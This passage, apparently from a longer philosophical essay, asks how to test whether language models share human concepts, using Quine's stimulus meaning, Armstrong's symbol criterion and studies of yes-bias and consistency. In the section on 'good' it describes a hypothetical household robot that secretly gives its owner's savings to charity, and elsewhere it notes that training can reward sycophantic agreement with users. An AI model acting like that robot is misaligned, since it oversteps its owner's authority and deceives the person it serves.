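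Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea into a solution to the vector grounding problem. On their account, an internal state is about some feature of the world if training selected it for responding to that feature. Predicting text may select for such states in a few limited areas. Training on human preferences does so more directly, because people who rate a model's answers care whether the answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the model's states and outputs can be about the world, not that the model understands anything.

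Raters' judgements seem to give the model a real but indirect connection to the world. The raters have seen the things they judge, or have read something by someone who has. If they all share a mistake about berries, training will favour states that track the mistake. The model's contact with the world is only as good as the raters' judgement on the questions they happened to rate.

Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that any view that favours chatbots over the language models they are trained from leads to absurdity. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that training it as a chatbot changes nothing. The original and the chatbot then have exactly the same parameters, yet on such a view only the chatbot's words refer. If people copied and shared both files, the words of some copies would refer and those of others wouldn't, and nobody could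 tell which by examining the files.

This is an odd result, but externalists have accepted similar ones. Putnam's two thinkers were alike inside but referred to different liquids, and a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history. The objection does show that no test of what the system does could detect such a difference. It may also matter less than in 2021, since nearly all the systems people now talk to have had the extra training. Millière and Buckner add that when a system has learned by predicting words, it is a fallacy to infer that predicting words is all it does.

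Søgaard also thinks that a word's history can't be enough by itself. A model that has learned only that a capital letter tends to follow a full stop is connected to its training text as surely as any other model, but nobody would say that it understands English. Similarly, two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their words have the same history, but the first model seems to have understood something that the second has not. These are good objections to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen were defending the weaker claim that a model's words refer, and Luke's case suggests that reference takes very little understanding.

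Søgaard's own view combines the two approaches. He counts five standard positions, ranging from the view that models have no semantics at all to the view that only chatbots' words refer, and defends a sixth, that language models have both inferences and reference. On his view, reference can come either from a word's history or from the way a model's internal states are organised. A name like "Peano" depends mainly on history, while a colour word depends more on organisation. He calls the reference that comes from internal organisation "weak" because it connects the model's states with other representations, such as those of an image model, and not with the world itself. This distinction is sensible, and it fits what stimulus meaning can test, because a person who can't pick out anything red is missing something about "red", whereas nobody is expected to recognise Peano by sight.

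### Giving the robot its eyes back

The leading models of 2026 take pictures as well as text and can use tools such as web browsers. Picture input restores Carnap's organ A, so an investigator can show the model a picture of a rabbit, ask "Rabbit?", and compare its verdict with a person's.

A single photograph still lacks the changing pattern of light that Quine had in mind as a stimulation, and a video clip comes closer. Adding pictures also doesn't remove the collateral information. The model that reported hydrants in street scenes without any was behaving rather like a local speaker who has seen the rabbit-fly, except that people looking at the same street would have said no.

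Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that taking in images, or having a body, is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the grounding problem. Images aren't sufficient because a picture reaches the network as vectors, just as text does, and what those vectors are about depends on what training selected them to track. The snow classifier, for example, took in only pictures, and its label "Wolf" tracked snow.

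More surprisingly, images aren't necessary. Suppose a text-only model can consult a thermometer, which returns "32 °C". The reading is text, but the air temperature determined it, not a writer. If the model answers yes to "Warm?" when the reading is high and no when it is low, its answers vary with the air temperature, as a person's do. In Davidson's terms, the model's answers and the person's share a cause. Kemp also uses a thermometer to measure the warmth at a person's cheek, so the model receives the same figure he would record. Quine would also have recognised the case. He notes on page 6 that "The mixture is at 180°C" can count as an observation sentence among chemists, because anyone in the group can read the instrument.

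Tools also let a system act, and so get evidence it otherwise couldn't. Piantadosi and Hill noted in 2022 that even models with images couldn't simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings. A system that can request another picture could look for a wolf on grass to find out whether snow matters. Other evidence requires a body, since a model can't use a web browser to take hold of a baseball and discover that it is solid.

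A shared cause doesn't guarantee matching verdicts. Kemp recalls Boyle, Locke and Berkeley's observation that the same thing can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other, depending on the state of each hand. Someone who has just taken a hand out of iced water may say yes to "Warm?" at 11 °C, while the model with the thermometer would say no. This difference might go unnoticed for years if people only asked the model about the weather.

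## How can the test be run on an artificial system?

The model with the thermometer agrees with people about "Warm?" only in some conditions, so anyone making a claim about what its word means has to specify which conditions the claim covers. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong includes this requirement in his definition of a symbol in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). A variable X inside a system is a *symbol* for a feature x of the world, relative to a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well within E.

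Armstrong thinks people already argue about understanding in roughly this way. Someone claims that a machine understands a word and gives an example where it does well, and a sceptic replies with a case where it fails. Once they specify which environments they mean, they may find that both are right.

### Black cats and white dogs

One measure of how well X predicts x is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about x. In bits, it is

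I(X; x) = Σ P(X, x) · log₂ [ P(X, x) / (P(X) · P(x)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of values that X and x can take. If X and x are independent, P(X, x) equals P(X) · P(x), so every logarithm is zero and X carries no information about x. If x is a yes-or-no matter with even odds and X settles it, X carries 1 bit, which is all there is to know.

In Armstrong's example, somebody trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Suppose there are 50 of each, and the network learns to output "yes" for anything black. The first two rows below are its training pictures, and the other two are pictures an investigator adds later.

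| Scenes | Number | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black cats | 50 | yes |
| White dogs | 50 | no |
| White cats | 50 | no |
| Black dogs | 50 | yes |

In the training pictures, half the animals are cats and half are dogs, and the answer is yes for every cat and no for every dog. The yes-and-cat term is therefore ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = ½, and the no-and-dog term is the same, so the answer carries 1 bit of information about "cat". It also carries 1 bit about "black", because all the cats are black and none of the dogs are.

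Over all 200 scenes, the answer still carries 1 bit about "black". But now only a quarter of the scenes show a cat and get a yes, the share expected by chance. Each of the four terms for "cat" is ¼ · log₂(¼ / ¼), so the answer carries 0 bits about "cat".

Armstrong says that, within the training environment, it makes no real sense to ask whether the output means "cat" or "black". Both labels describe the training pictures equally well. But the network was already disposed to give a positive output for a black dog before anyone showed it one, so only "black" predicts how it will respond to new pictures.

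The mix of scenes affects the figures. If the investigator adds only five white cats and five black dogs, the answer still carries about 0.56 bits about "cat", even though the network sorts entirely by colour. An investigator who didn't also calculate the figure for "black" could easily mistake this for a partial grasp of "cat".

Mutual information has two other drawbacks for comparing a machine with people. It ignores which answer is which, so a network that answered no to every cat and yes to every dog would score a full bit for "cat". It also depends on how common the feature is. If one scene in 100 contains a rabbit, the initial uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and even a perfect detector can't score higher. As an alternative, Armstrong suggests conditional entropy, the uncertainty about x that remains once X is known. With rabbits this rare, though, a machine that always answered no would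 leave only 0.08 bits of uncertainty and look almost perfect. An investigator can avoid the first drawback by counting matching verdicts, and the second by including about as many scenes with rabbits as without.

### Thermostats, people and adversaries

The philosopher John Searle argued that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature. Armstrong takes the underlying objection to be that the thermostat's internal variable stops tracking the temperature outside a narrow range of conditions. He compares the thermostat with a person who badly wants to report the right temperature and may use instruments, and with an idealised superintelligent robot with the same goal. The table covers all three in five sets of environments.

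| Environments | Thermostat | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | tracks | tracks | tracks |
| Typical conditions | sometimes fails | tracks | tracks |
| A rather stupid adversary | fails | generally tracks | tracks |
| A very clever adversary | fails | fails | tracks |
| Every possible environment | fails | fails | fails in some |

Typical conditions can include someone leaving the thermostat's thermometer in the sun. A person would move it into the shade, but the thermostat registers a high temperature. Its variable tracks the current in its wire much better than it tracks the temperature, so Armstrong thinks "measuring current" describes it better than "measuring temperature". "Detecting snow" is a better description of the snow classifier for the same reason.

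Armstrong is unsure whether a person fooled by a clever adversary still understands temperature. He points out that the person might correct the mistake if given the right information, whereas no information would help the thermostat. An investigator can apply this distinction to a model that gives a wrong answer by telling it what it missed and seeing whether its verdict changes.

Armstrong later decided that temperature was a poor example, because people aren't very sensitive to it. *Syntax vs semantics* (2019) instead uses the example of detecting an intruder in a greenhouse. A door alarm fails if the intruder climbs through a window, and a heat-sensitive camera fails if somebody sprays its lens with paint that blocks infrared. A human guard is harder to fool than either, but an intruder disguised as a table might get past the guard and still show up on the camera. Similarly, people and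 AI systems probably each get some cases right that the other gets wrong, so when they disagree, somebody still has to find out which is mistaken.

### Rivals that no scene can separate

Armstrong applies the same criterion to "gavagai". Enough observations will show whether the speaker's internal state better predicts rabbits or, say, a storm that night. No experiment in any environment the speaker normally encounters will separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", so Armstrong counts the two as synonymous in those environments. A very strange situation might separate them, but then it would be unclear whether the speaker had meant one all along or was extending the word to a new case. This approach sets aside Quine's question about reference, which is reasonable here because the answer makes no practical difference.

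Armstrong's worry about strange situations is less serious for a language model than for a person. Asking someone about a creature halfway between a man and a lion may lead them to make up their mind about it, and after that nobody can ask them afresh. With a model, an investigator can ask the same question in a hundred separate conversations. If the model gives the same verdict in nearly all of them, it was disposed to give that verdict before anyone asked.

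### Who chooses the variables?

Armstrong admits that he assumed the variables. Commenters on the post objected that this assumes most of what needs explaining, since somebody has already divided both the system and the world into features.

Investigators have too many variables to choose from. Armstrong later considered a guard with an internal variable that is on when the guard believes there is an intruder. Suppose there is a waterfall nearby. Someone could list every state the waterfall was in while the variable was on, and define x as the waterfall's being in one of those states. The guard's variable would then predict x perfectly, though it has nothing to do with waterfalls. Armstrong proposes penalising complicated definitions and requiring that x make sense without reference to the guard. This resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, and it too leaves investigators to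 judge what makes sense.

A similar problem arises inside the system. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could estimate the temperature far more accurately than the person can. That estimate would be a function of the person's internal state, but it wouldn't be the person's concept of temperature.

A test of yes-or-no answers avoids the internal problem, because the answer itself serves as X. But the investigator still has to think of the right candidates for x. Colour is an obvious candidate when all the cats are black. If the network had instead picked up on a difference between the cameras used for the two sets of pictures, adding white cats and black dogs might not reveal it.

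### Translating a machine's private code

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. A much shorter document gives some texts in both Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia contains nearly all the information, but people need the short document to read it.

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of neural networks that had learned to play cooperative games, such as driving two cars across a junction when neither driver can see the other. The networks sent each other lists of 64 numbers, which they could learn to use in any way that helped. Nobody speaks both this "neuralese" and English, and a network might not send the message that a person would in the same situation.

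The researchers matched messages through the situations that go with them. A message gives the listener a *belief*, which here means a probability for each situation the speaker might be in. The best English translation of a neuralese message is the one that produces the most similar belief. They measured the difference between two beliefs, β and β′, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(s) · log [ β(s) / β′(s) ]

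where s ranges over the possible situations, and averaged it over the contexts in which speakers would use the messages.

In one of their examples, two languages describe three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides and a large shape with few sides. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "many" and "few". Someone who hears "hexagon" is certain which shape it is. Someone who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of ½, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. "Few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, so its divergence is infinite, and the method translates "hexagon" as "many".

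Now suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", according to the size of the shape. "Many" leaves the listener guessing, while "few" guarantees the right lever, because the only shape with few sides is large. A translator who cared only about results would choose "few" and give the listener a false belief. Andreas and colleagues preferred true beliefs, because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them. A test of shared concepts should also favor true beliefs, because a translation that gets good results from false ones would conceal the differences the investigator is looking for.

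They also prove a limit on how much this preference can reduce the reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the listener acts rationally and the divergence is at most D, then the translated pair's expected reward is at most √(2D) below that of a pair with a common language. The limit is uninformative in the hexagon case, where √(2D) is more than 1, because the two expected rewards can't differ by more than 1 anyway. With a D of 0.02, the reduction would be at most 0.2.

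The method worked well in games where one player had to tell another which of two colours or two birds was the target. In the driving game, which was harder, listeners tried to work out from a translated message which of two situations the speaker was in, and guessing would have been right half the time. The networks were right 61% of the time with messages translated from English, compared with 85% with each other's untranslated messages. Simulated human listeners were right 57% of the time with messages translated from neuralese, and these simulations agreed with real people's judgements 77% of the time in this game.

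These translators only listen, without asking the questions Quine thought necessary, so the method could mistranslate a word for animals as "goat". The networks in the study could not answer a question such as "Animal?". Current chatbots can, but because they answer in English, people may assume too readily that their words need no translation.

### Carnap's robot with a language model

Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, put questions of this kind to GPT-4. He gave the model a definition of "planet" and a short Wikipedia summary of an object. The model wrote an argument about whether the object was a planet, then answered "positive" or "negative". Allen tested 100 objects, half of which counted as planets in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers help to maintain. He repeated the test with two other definitions of "planet", and then had the model classify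 100 people under three definitions of "woman".

GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 96 to 98 of the 100 cases each time. Allen reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.96. *Kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 98%, and chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is 0.48 / 0.5, or 0.96. Allen sided with the model in 12 of the 18 disagreements. For example, Wikidata listed an object as a planet, but the object's Wikipedia summary called it a brown dwarf, which is something between a planet and a star.

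These scores are implausibly high for one of the definitions. The International Astronomical Union's final definition of 2006 requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight known objects meet it. Yet GPT-4, given this definition, said yes to 49 of the 50 Wikidata planets, so at least 41 of those answers contradict it. The model seems to have relied on its ordinary use of "planet", which happens to match Wikidata's. This is useful for comparing concepts, but it undermines the claim that GPT-4 was applying the definition.

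Allen compares his set-up to Carnap's robot and develops the comparison in *Carnap's Robot Redux*. He proposes adding a description of a possible world to the question, so that the model's verdicts can be treated as an intension. An investigator could then ask about cases that don't exist, as Carnap's linguist asked Karl about the unicorn.

The set-up differs from Carnap's in three ways that matter for a test. GPT-4 received a definition, so its answers don't necessarily show how it already used the word. The descriptions could contain the word being tested, since a Wikipedia article about a planet will usually call it a planet or an exoplanet. GPT-4 also couldn't abstain, because Allen told it to answer "negative" whenever it lacked the information to be sure. For example, one of his definitions of "woman", from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, refers to a person's systematic subordination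 in society. GPT-4 noted that a two-line summary of the Austrian politician Waltraud Klasnic didn't mention this, and answered "negative". In Carnap's terms, the instruction treats everything in the zone of vagueness as something the word excludes.

### A protocol

An investigator who wants to know whether a model shares people's concept of a wolf could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the word, and specify the scenes that the result should cover. These might be all the photographs that a network of wildlife cameras takes in a year.
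2. Draw a random sample of those scenes. They should be new, because a model may have seen older pictures and their labels during training.
3. List rival meanings that would fit most of the sample, and add scenes that separate them. If the rival to "wolf" is "snow", the test needs wolves on grass and huskies in snow. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations and ten give 1,024, so the investigator will have to decide which rivals are worth the trouble.
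4. Show the same files to the model and to a group of people, and ask them all the same question. Start a new conversation with the model for each scene. Include a few blank pictures too. Quine counted a stimulation only if it could change the verdict, and a model that always gives the same answer as it does to a blank picture isn't responding to the scene.
5. Let everybody answer "can't tell".
6. Compare the set of scenes that people say yes to with the model's set, and do the same for the noes.

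Suppose that 200 scenes give the invented results below, where the majority verdict stands for the people.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Model: can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| People: no | 3 | 85 | 2 |
| People: can't tell | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The model gives the same verdict as the people on 176 scenes, or 88%, and the opposite verdict on 11. The bottom row covers the ten scenes that people can't judge. The model gives a verdict on seven of these, and six of the seven are yes. This row would not exist if everyone had been forced to choose between yes and no.

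Whether 11 contradictions is a lot depends on how often people contradict each other, which the investigator can measure by comparing each person with the majority of the others. The standard Rane and colleagues propose is that a model should be about as close to people as they are to one another. The model would meet that standard if a typical person contradicted the majority on ten scenes, but would fall well short if a typical person did so on only one. The kind of scene also matters. Eight missed wolves that were all standing on grass would be far more worrying than eight that were blurred.

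### When the verdicts differ

A disagreement can have causes other than a difference in concepts. Allen and Groth (2024), in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, extended Allen's method to 39 categories from two databases and seven language models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, reached a kappa of 0.66 on Wikidata and 0.79 on CaLiGraph, a database that software extracts from Wikipedia. One of the two researchers then reviewed the 213 cases where GPT-4 disagreed with a database. He attributed 41% of them to the database, 29% to a lack of information in the description, and 30% to the model's reasoning. If this one person's judgement is roughly right, most of the disagreements didn't come from the model's reasoning.

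In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) also tried to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about words. They gave nine models 250 statements from Wikidata, each with a matching Wikipedia summary. When a model rejected a statement, GPT-4o used the model's explanation to judge whether the dispute was over the meaning of a word. It found such disputes in 4% to 26% of the statements, depending on the model. For example, one model denied that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar isn't a primary ingredient.

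The chocolate case is convincing because the model evidently knew that people add sugar to chocolate. The percentages are much less convincing, because Allen and Groth acknowledge that no person checked GPT-4o's decisions, and GPT-4o was also one of the nine models and had the lowest rate. Another difficulty is Quine's objection that evidence can't always separate meaning from belief, but an investigator can still make progress on particular cases by supplying the missing fact. If a model denies that an animal is a wolf because it has mistaken it for a dog, it should change its answer on learning that the animal's parents were wolves, whereas a model that applies "wolf" only to animals in snow would have no reason to.

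### What 300 agreements prove

Suppose that the model and the people agree on all 300 scenes in a random sample. They may still disagree on some of the scenes that the investigator didn't draw. If they disagree on a proportion p of all such scenes, the chance of drawing 300 without finding a disagreement is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, the chance of 300 agreements in a row is 0.049. A disagreement rate of 1% or more would therefore produce no disagreements less than one time in 20, which is what it means to say that the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n agreements with no disagreements give an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 scenes and 0.1% for 3,000. A single disagreement among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

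The calculation is valid only if the scenes are independent of each other. Three hundred frames from one video of one wolf are not independent, so they provide little more evidence than a single frame would. The scenes that the investigator added to separate rival meanings also don't belong in the calculation, because they weren't drawn at random. The random sample is used to estimate how often the model and people disagree, while the added scenes show whether they disagree for a particular reason. If an investigator tests 100 words in this way, and the true rate of disagreement is 1% for each, about five words will show no disagreement by chance.

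The limit also applies only to scenes sampled in the same way as the test scenes. Suppose wolves and snow go together so reliably where the cameras stand that only one scene in 1,000 has one without the other. The snow classifier would then have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of agreeing with people on all 300 scenes. The conclusion that it disagrees with people less than 1% of the time would be correct for those cameras. But at a sled-dog kennel in winter, the same classifier could be wrong about nearly every animal.

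Testing more random scenes from the same cameras is an inefficient way to discover this. With 3,000 of them, the classifier would still have about a 5% chance of a clean result, whereas one picture of a husky in the snow would expose it. Armstrong's adversaries suggest a more systematic method, which is to search for scenes where the model and people disagree. People should see the same scenes, since a picture that fools both them and the model is no evidence of a difference. A search that finds no disagreement still doesn't establish a disagreement rate like 1%, because the strength of the evidence depends on how good the searcher was.

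### The black dog of "good"

The protocol suits words like "wolf", where people can usually reach a verdict by looking. The word "good" is less closely tied to observation. If a picture shows a woman taking a wallet out of a bag, hardly anyone can say whether she is doing something good without knowing whose wallet it is. A written description can include this information, so the investigator would do better to present descriptions, as with organ B of Carnap's robot. But a model's answer then depends on how it understands the other words in the description, such as "steal" or "owner", so the investigator would need to test some of those first.

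Armstrong thinks that "good" is fairly well defined for human beings as they are now. The word has what he calls a web of connotations, such as being kind, considerate and loyal, and we can call a person good if they score highly on most of these. This definition is much more complicated than that of temperature, but it works in a wide range of environments. As with temperature, a clever enough adversary could mislead people about who is good.

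Something other than a person may have some of the connotations of "good" without the others. Armstrong describes two ways of extending the word to such cases. "EAGood", named after effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, narrows the word to something closer to a measurable quantity. "MundaneGood" tries to keep all the connotations. A household robot that secretly gives its owner's savings to a charity, and thereby saves several lives, might count as EAGood, but it has been neither loyal nor considerate. This case separates two meanings of "good" that ordinary examples don't distinguish, as the black dog did for "cat".

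Nobody would hesitate to say that a black dog is not a cat, but people might well be divided about the robot. Armstrong advises checking that a word is clearly defined in an unusual environment before concluding that a system fails to understand it there. He thinks "natural", for instance, is well defined only in very narrow sets of environments. If people split evenly over the robot, there is no majority verdict for the model to match. The investigator can still report that people are divided, and may also be able to report that the model consistently gives one answer.

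Armstrong later worked on how an AI system could sensibly extend a concept to situations unlike those it learned the concept from. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) gives the example of a system that has learned to recognise hot dogs and then sees a new combination of sausage and bread. Mislabelling the sandwich would do little harm. But deciding how to apply "good" to robots is partly a moral matter, and a record of how people use the word now doesn't settle it. A model could agree with people about 300 everyday acts of kindness and cruelty and still approve of emptying their savings accounts.

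## Can a language model's yes or no be read as assent?

To count how often a model agrees with people about wolves or kindness, an investigator must be able to recognise a yes. Quine's linguist can't do this at first, so he guesses whether "Evet" or "Yok" means yes and then tests the guess.

A chatbot's "Yes" shows only that the model gave that word a high probability as the next piece of text. The picture may have caused that, or the wording of the question, or something the user said earlier. Hardly anyone thinks to check whether the word expresses assent, because the chatbot writes in English. Even among people, "yes" doesn't always express the same judgment. If someone points to an animal that isn't a wolf and asks "Isn't that a wolf?", a Japanese speaker will usually answer with the word for yes, and an English speaker will say no.

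*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports a related problem with models that judged stories in several languages. Switching which of two paired terms the question named changed the models' judgement in 27% of cases when they had to answer with a label, but in only 8% when they answered in a sentence of their own. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from requiring a label.

An investigator can adapt one of the linguist's tests, repeating people's own remarks back to them. Suppose the model captions a picture "A rabbit is sitting by a fence". The investigator shows it the same picture in a new conversation and asks "Is a rabbit sitting by a fence?" If "yes" signals assent, the model should nearly always say yes, and should say no when the caption comes from a different picture. The linguist's other test, seeing which word leaves people calmer, is useless here because developers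 train assistants to stay polite when somebody contradicts them.

### The same picture, a different answer

Quine held that if a speaker says yes after a stimulation and later says no after the same one, the sentence has changed its meaning for that speaker. That would be an odd conclusion about a language model, which may give both answers within a second because a program picks its words partly at random. It makes more sense to treat a model's disposition to say yes as a probability, such as 70% for a model that says yes to a picture in 70 conversations out of 100.

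Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 multimodal models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. They had already given 1,667 adults the same task. Each model saw four labelled examples first, and the researchers ran the test six times with different examples. On average, the answer for 25.7% of the portraits changed at least once across the six runs.

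Some answers changed even when the examples stayed the same. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.1% of the portraits between two runs with identical prompts, compared with 11.4% when the examples differed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 1.5% and 6.8%, so the examples mattered much more. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models on 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction, also distinguishes the effect of changing a prompt from the variation between identical runs. An investigator who doesn't repeat the identical question can't tell how much of a change is due to the new wording.

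The order of the options can matter even more. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written German texts. OLMo 2, before its training as an assistant, answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages when the prompt named the two options in one order, and for none of them when the order was reversed.

The latest models are much more consistent. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, then swapped the order of the responses. GPT-4.1 changed its choice for 7.7% of the pairs in one collection and 26.3% in another, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 1.3% and 0.9%. Astra also made the same decisions in all 96 repeated trials and in all 48 trials with a reworded instruction.

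Results for rewording vary widely between studies. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of test questions when they were paraphrased. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 kept its verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%) under a modified instruction. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five model families gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded moral scenarios, though ten scenarios are too few to estimate a rate. These tasks differ too much to compare directly, so an investigator would have to measure stability for the word and model in question. Stability also proves little by itself, since a model that says yes to everything never changes its answer.

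### A yes for everything

Suppose that 80% of an investigator's scenes deserve a yes, and that a model says yes to 90% of them at random, without regard to what they show. It will agree with people on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74% of the scenes. Cohen's kappa, the measure Allen used, compares this with the agreement that chance would produce. Here chance would also produce 74%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), which is 0.

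Raw agreement even goes up when the model's answers depend less on the proportions. If the model answered yes to every scene, it would agree with people on 80% of them, and kappa would still be 0.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart from which answer the judge leans towards. Let H be the proportion of yeses among the scenes that deserve one, and F the proportion among the scenes that don't. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the two measures as

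d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell the cases apart, and a negative c means that the judge leans towards yes. The invented models below both say yes to 90% of the scenes, but only one of them responds to what the scenes show.

| | Answers at random | Leans towards yes but responds to the scene |
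|---|---|---|
| Yes where people say yes (H) | 90% | 95% |
| Yes where people say no (F) | 90% | 70% |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.31 |
| d′ | 0 | 1.12 |
| c | −1.28 | −1.08 |

The two look similar in raw agreement but not in kappa or d′. If the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) stay the same, changing the mix of scenes changes kappa but not d′. But d′ is undefined for a model that always says yes, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total. With 160 scenes that deserve a yes and 40 that don't, this gives such a model a d′ of about 0.5 rather than 0, so it is safer to use equal numbers of each.

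Real models can be almost this bad. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 multimodal model, on pairs of questions in which the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. On Winoground, a collection whose captions differ only in word order, the model said yes 95.4% of the time. It got both answers right for 7.4% of the pairs, whereas tossing a coin would get 25%.

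Under Quine's definition, a stimulation belongs to a sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning only if it can turn a no into a yes. A model that never says no therefore has an empty stimulus meaning for every sentence, however often its yeses are right.

When asked only whether a picture contained some object, though, LLaVA-1.5 said yes 53% of the time, where 50% would have been right, and its accuracy was 87%. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on yes when a question depends on details it has failed to extract. They also shifted influence in the network's later layers from the standard text that opens every prompt to the picture and the question. This cut the yeses on Winoground to 75%, which means that many of the original yeses had not depended on the picture.

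Further training can reverse a bias towards yes. The models in *VaPR* (2025) favoured yes before training on pairs of better and worse answers, and tended to favour no afterwards. The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning, but favouring no is also a bias.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests (an effect of about 10%, by an estimate he cites). He asked five models about legal texts, for example whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". When he instead asked "Is this clause valid?" in English, the number of negative verdicts rose by 31% to 203%. He then asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means the clause is valid, and concluded that models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

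His figures don't support that conclusion. GPT-4o chose the option in the position of "Valid" 2,129 times, so consistent answers would have included the same number of noes to the "disagree" question. It said no only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said no too rarely. Braun finds an increase because he compares these answers with how often the models had chosen "Void" or its equivalent. Compared with their original choices, all five models rejected the suggested statement more often under both questions, by saying yes to the "disagree" question and no to the other.

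Bias can hide how well a model distinguishes real portraits from AI ones. The adults in Kim and colleagues' study showed almost no bias at any age (c was about 0), while the models' c ranged from −1.10, a strong lean towards "AI", to +1.45, a strong lean towards "real". Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits and had a d′ of 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for young adults. But it also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI, so its accuracy, averaged over real and AI portraits, was no better than the young adults'.

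It is hard to say whether Claude Fable 5 has a different concept of a real photograph. It may just require stronger evidence before it answers "real", as one person may require a purer red than another before saying "Red". Stimulus meaning includes this threshold, so every photograph in that 22.7% would count as a difference. An investigator could tell the model that false accusations do serious harm and see whether the threshold moves. If it moves easily, it probably reflects the model's way of answering more than its concept.

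### The user's opinion and the assigned role

When a user shows a model a picture and adds "I'm fairly sure that's a wolf", the model may say yes because of the remark. Training will encourage such agreement if the people who rank the model's answers prefer ones that agree with them.

Some deference is reasonable, as when the local speaker in Quine's example took a bystander's word about a half-hidden animal. An investigator should therefore make the same remark to people as to the model and see how far their verdicts move. If the model answers yes to "Wolf?" for a clear picture of a poodle because the user called it a wolf, while people still say no, the model is responding to the user rather than the picture.

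Laubrock measured something similar, but gave the models a statistic instead of an opinion. He told them in one case that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in the other that 80% did. These proportions give odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so an ideal judge's odds for each text would be 16 times higher in the second case. Models without assistant training shifted by less than this, and most models with it shifted by more. Assistant training seems to have made these models rely more on what the prompt told them. A user's opinion might have the same effect, but it is weaker evidence than a known proportion.

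A model's yes may also reflect a role it has been assigned. Suppose a model is prompted to answer as a medieval monk who classes whales as fish, and it says yes when shown a whale and asked "Fish?" The investigator learns how the model portrays the monk, but little about how it would use "fish" outside that role. A linguist whose informant was rehearsing a play would have the same problem, but could question him again after the rehearsal.

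Many prompts assign a milder role, such as "You are an expert evaluator". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analysed 50 prompts that asked models to score the same items, and examined six differences in their wording, including framings like this one. None of the six reliably made different models agree more, so calling a model an expert does not replace testing it.

An investigator testing a language model might be measuring the disposition of any of at least three things: the network before its training as an assistant, the trained assistant, or the character that a prompt describes. Before assistant training, the network continues whatever text it receives. Given a dialogue between a toddler and a parent, it might have the toddler call a wolf "doggie" and the parent correct her, and neither line would be the network's own verdict.

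Laubrock's results show how much this choice matters. When Gemma 3 12B judged whether summaries of textbook chapters were by a human or an AI, d′ was 1.64 before its training as an assistant. After the training, it was 0.68 with the same plain prompt and 0.27 in the chat format that users see. Across six families of models and three kinds of text, the training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. But on another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, several models did badly before the training and much better after it. So neither version is always the better guide to what a model can distinguish.

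To find out whether users and a chatbot share a concept, an investigator should test the chatbot with the instructions it will have in use. The result then holds for that combination of model and instructions, so a company that changes the instructions may need to repeat the test.

### A model that recognises the test

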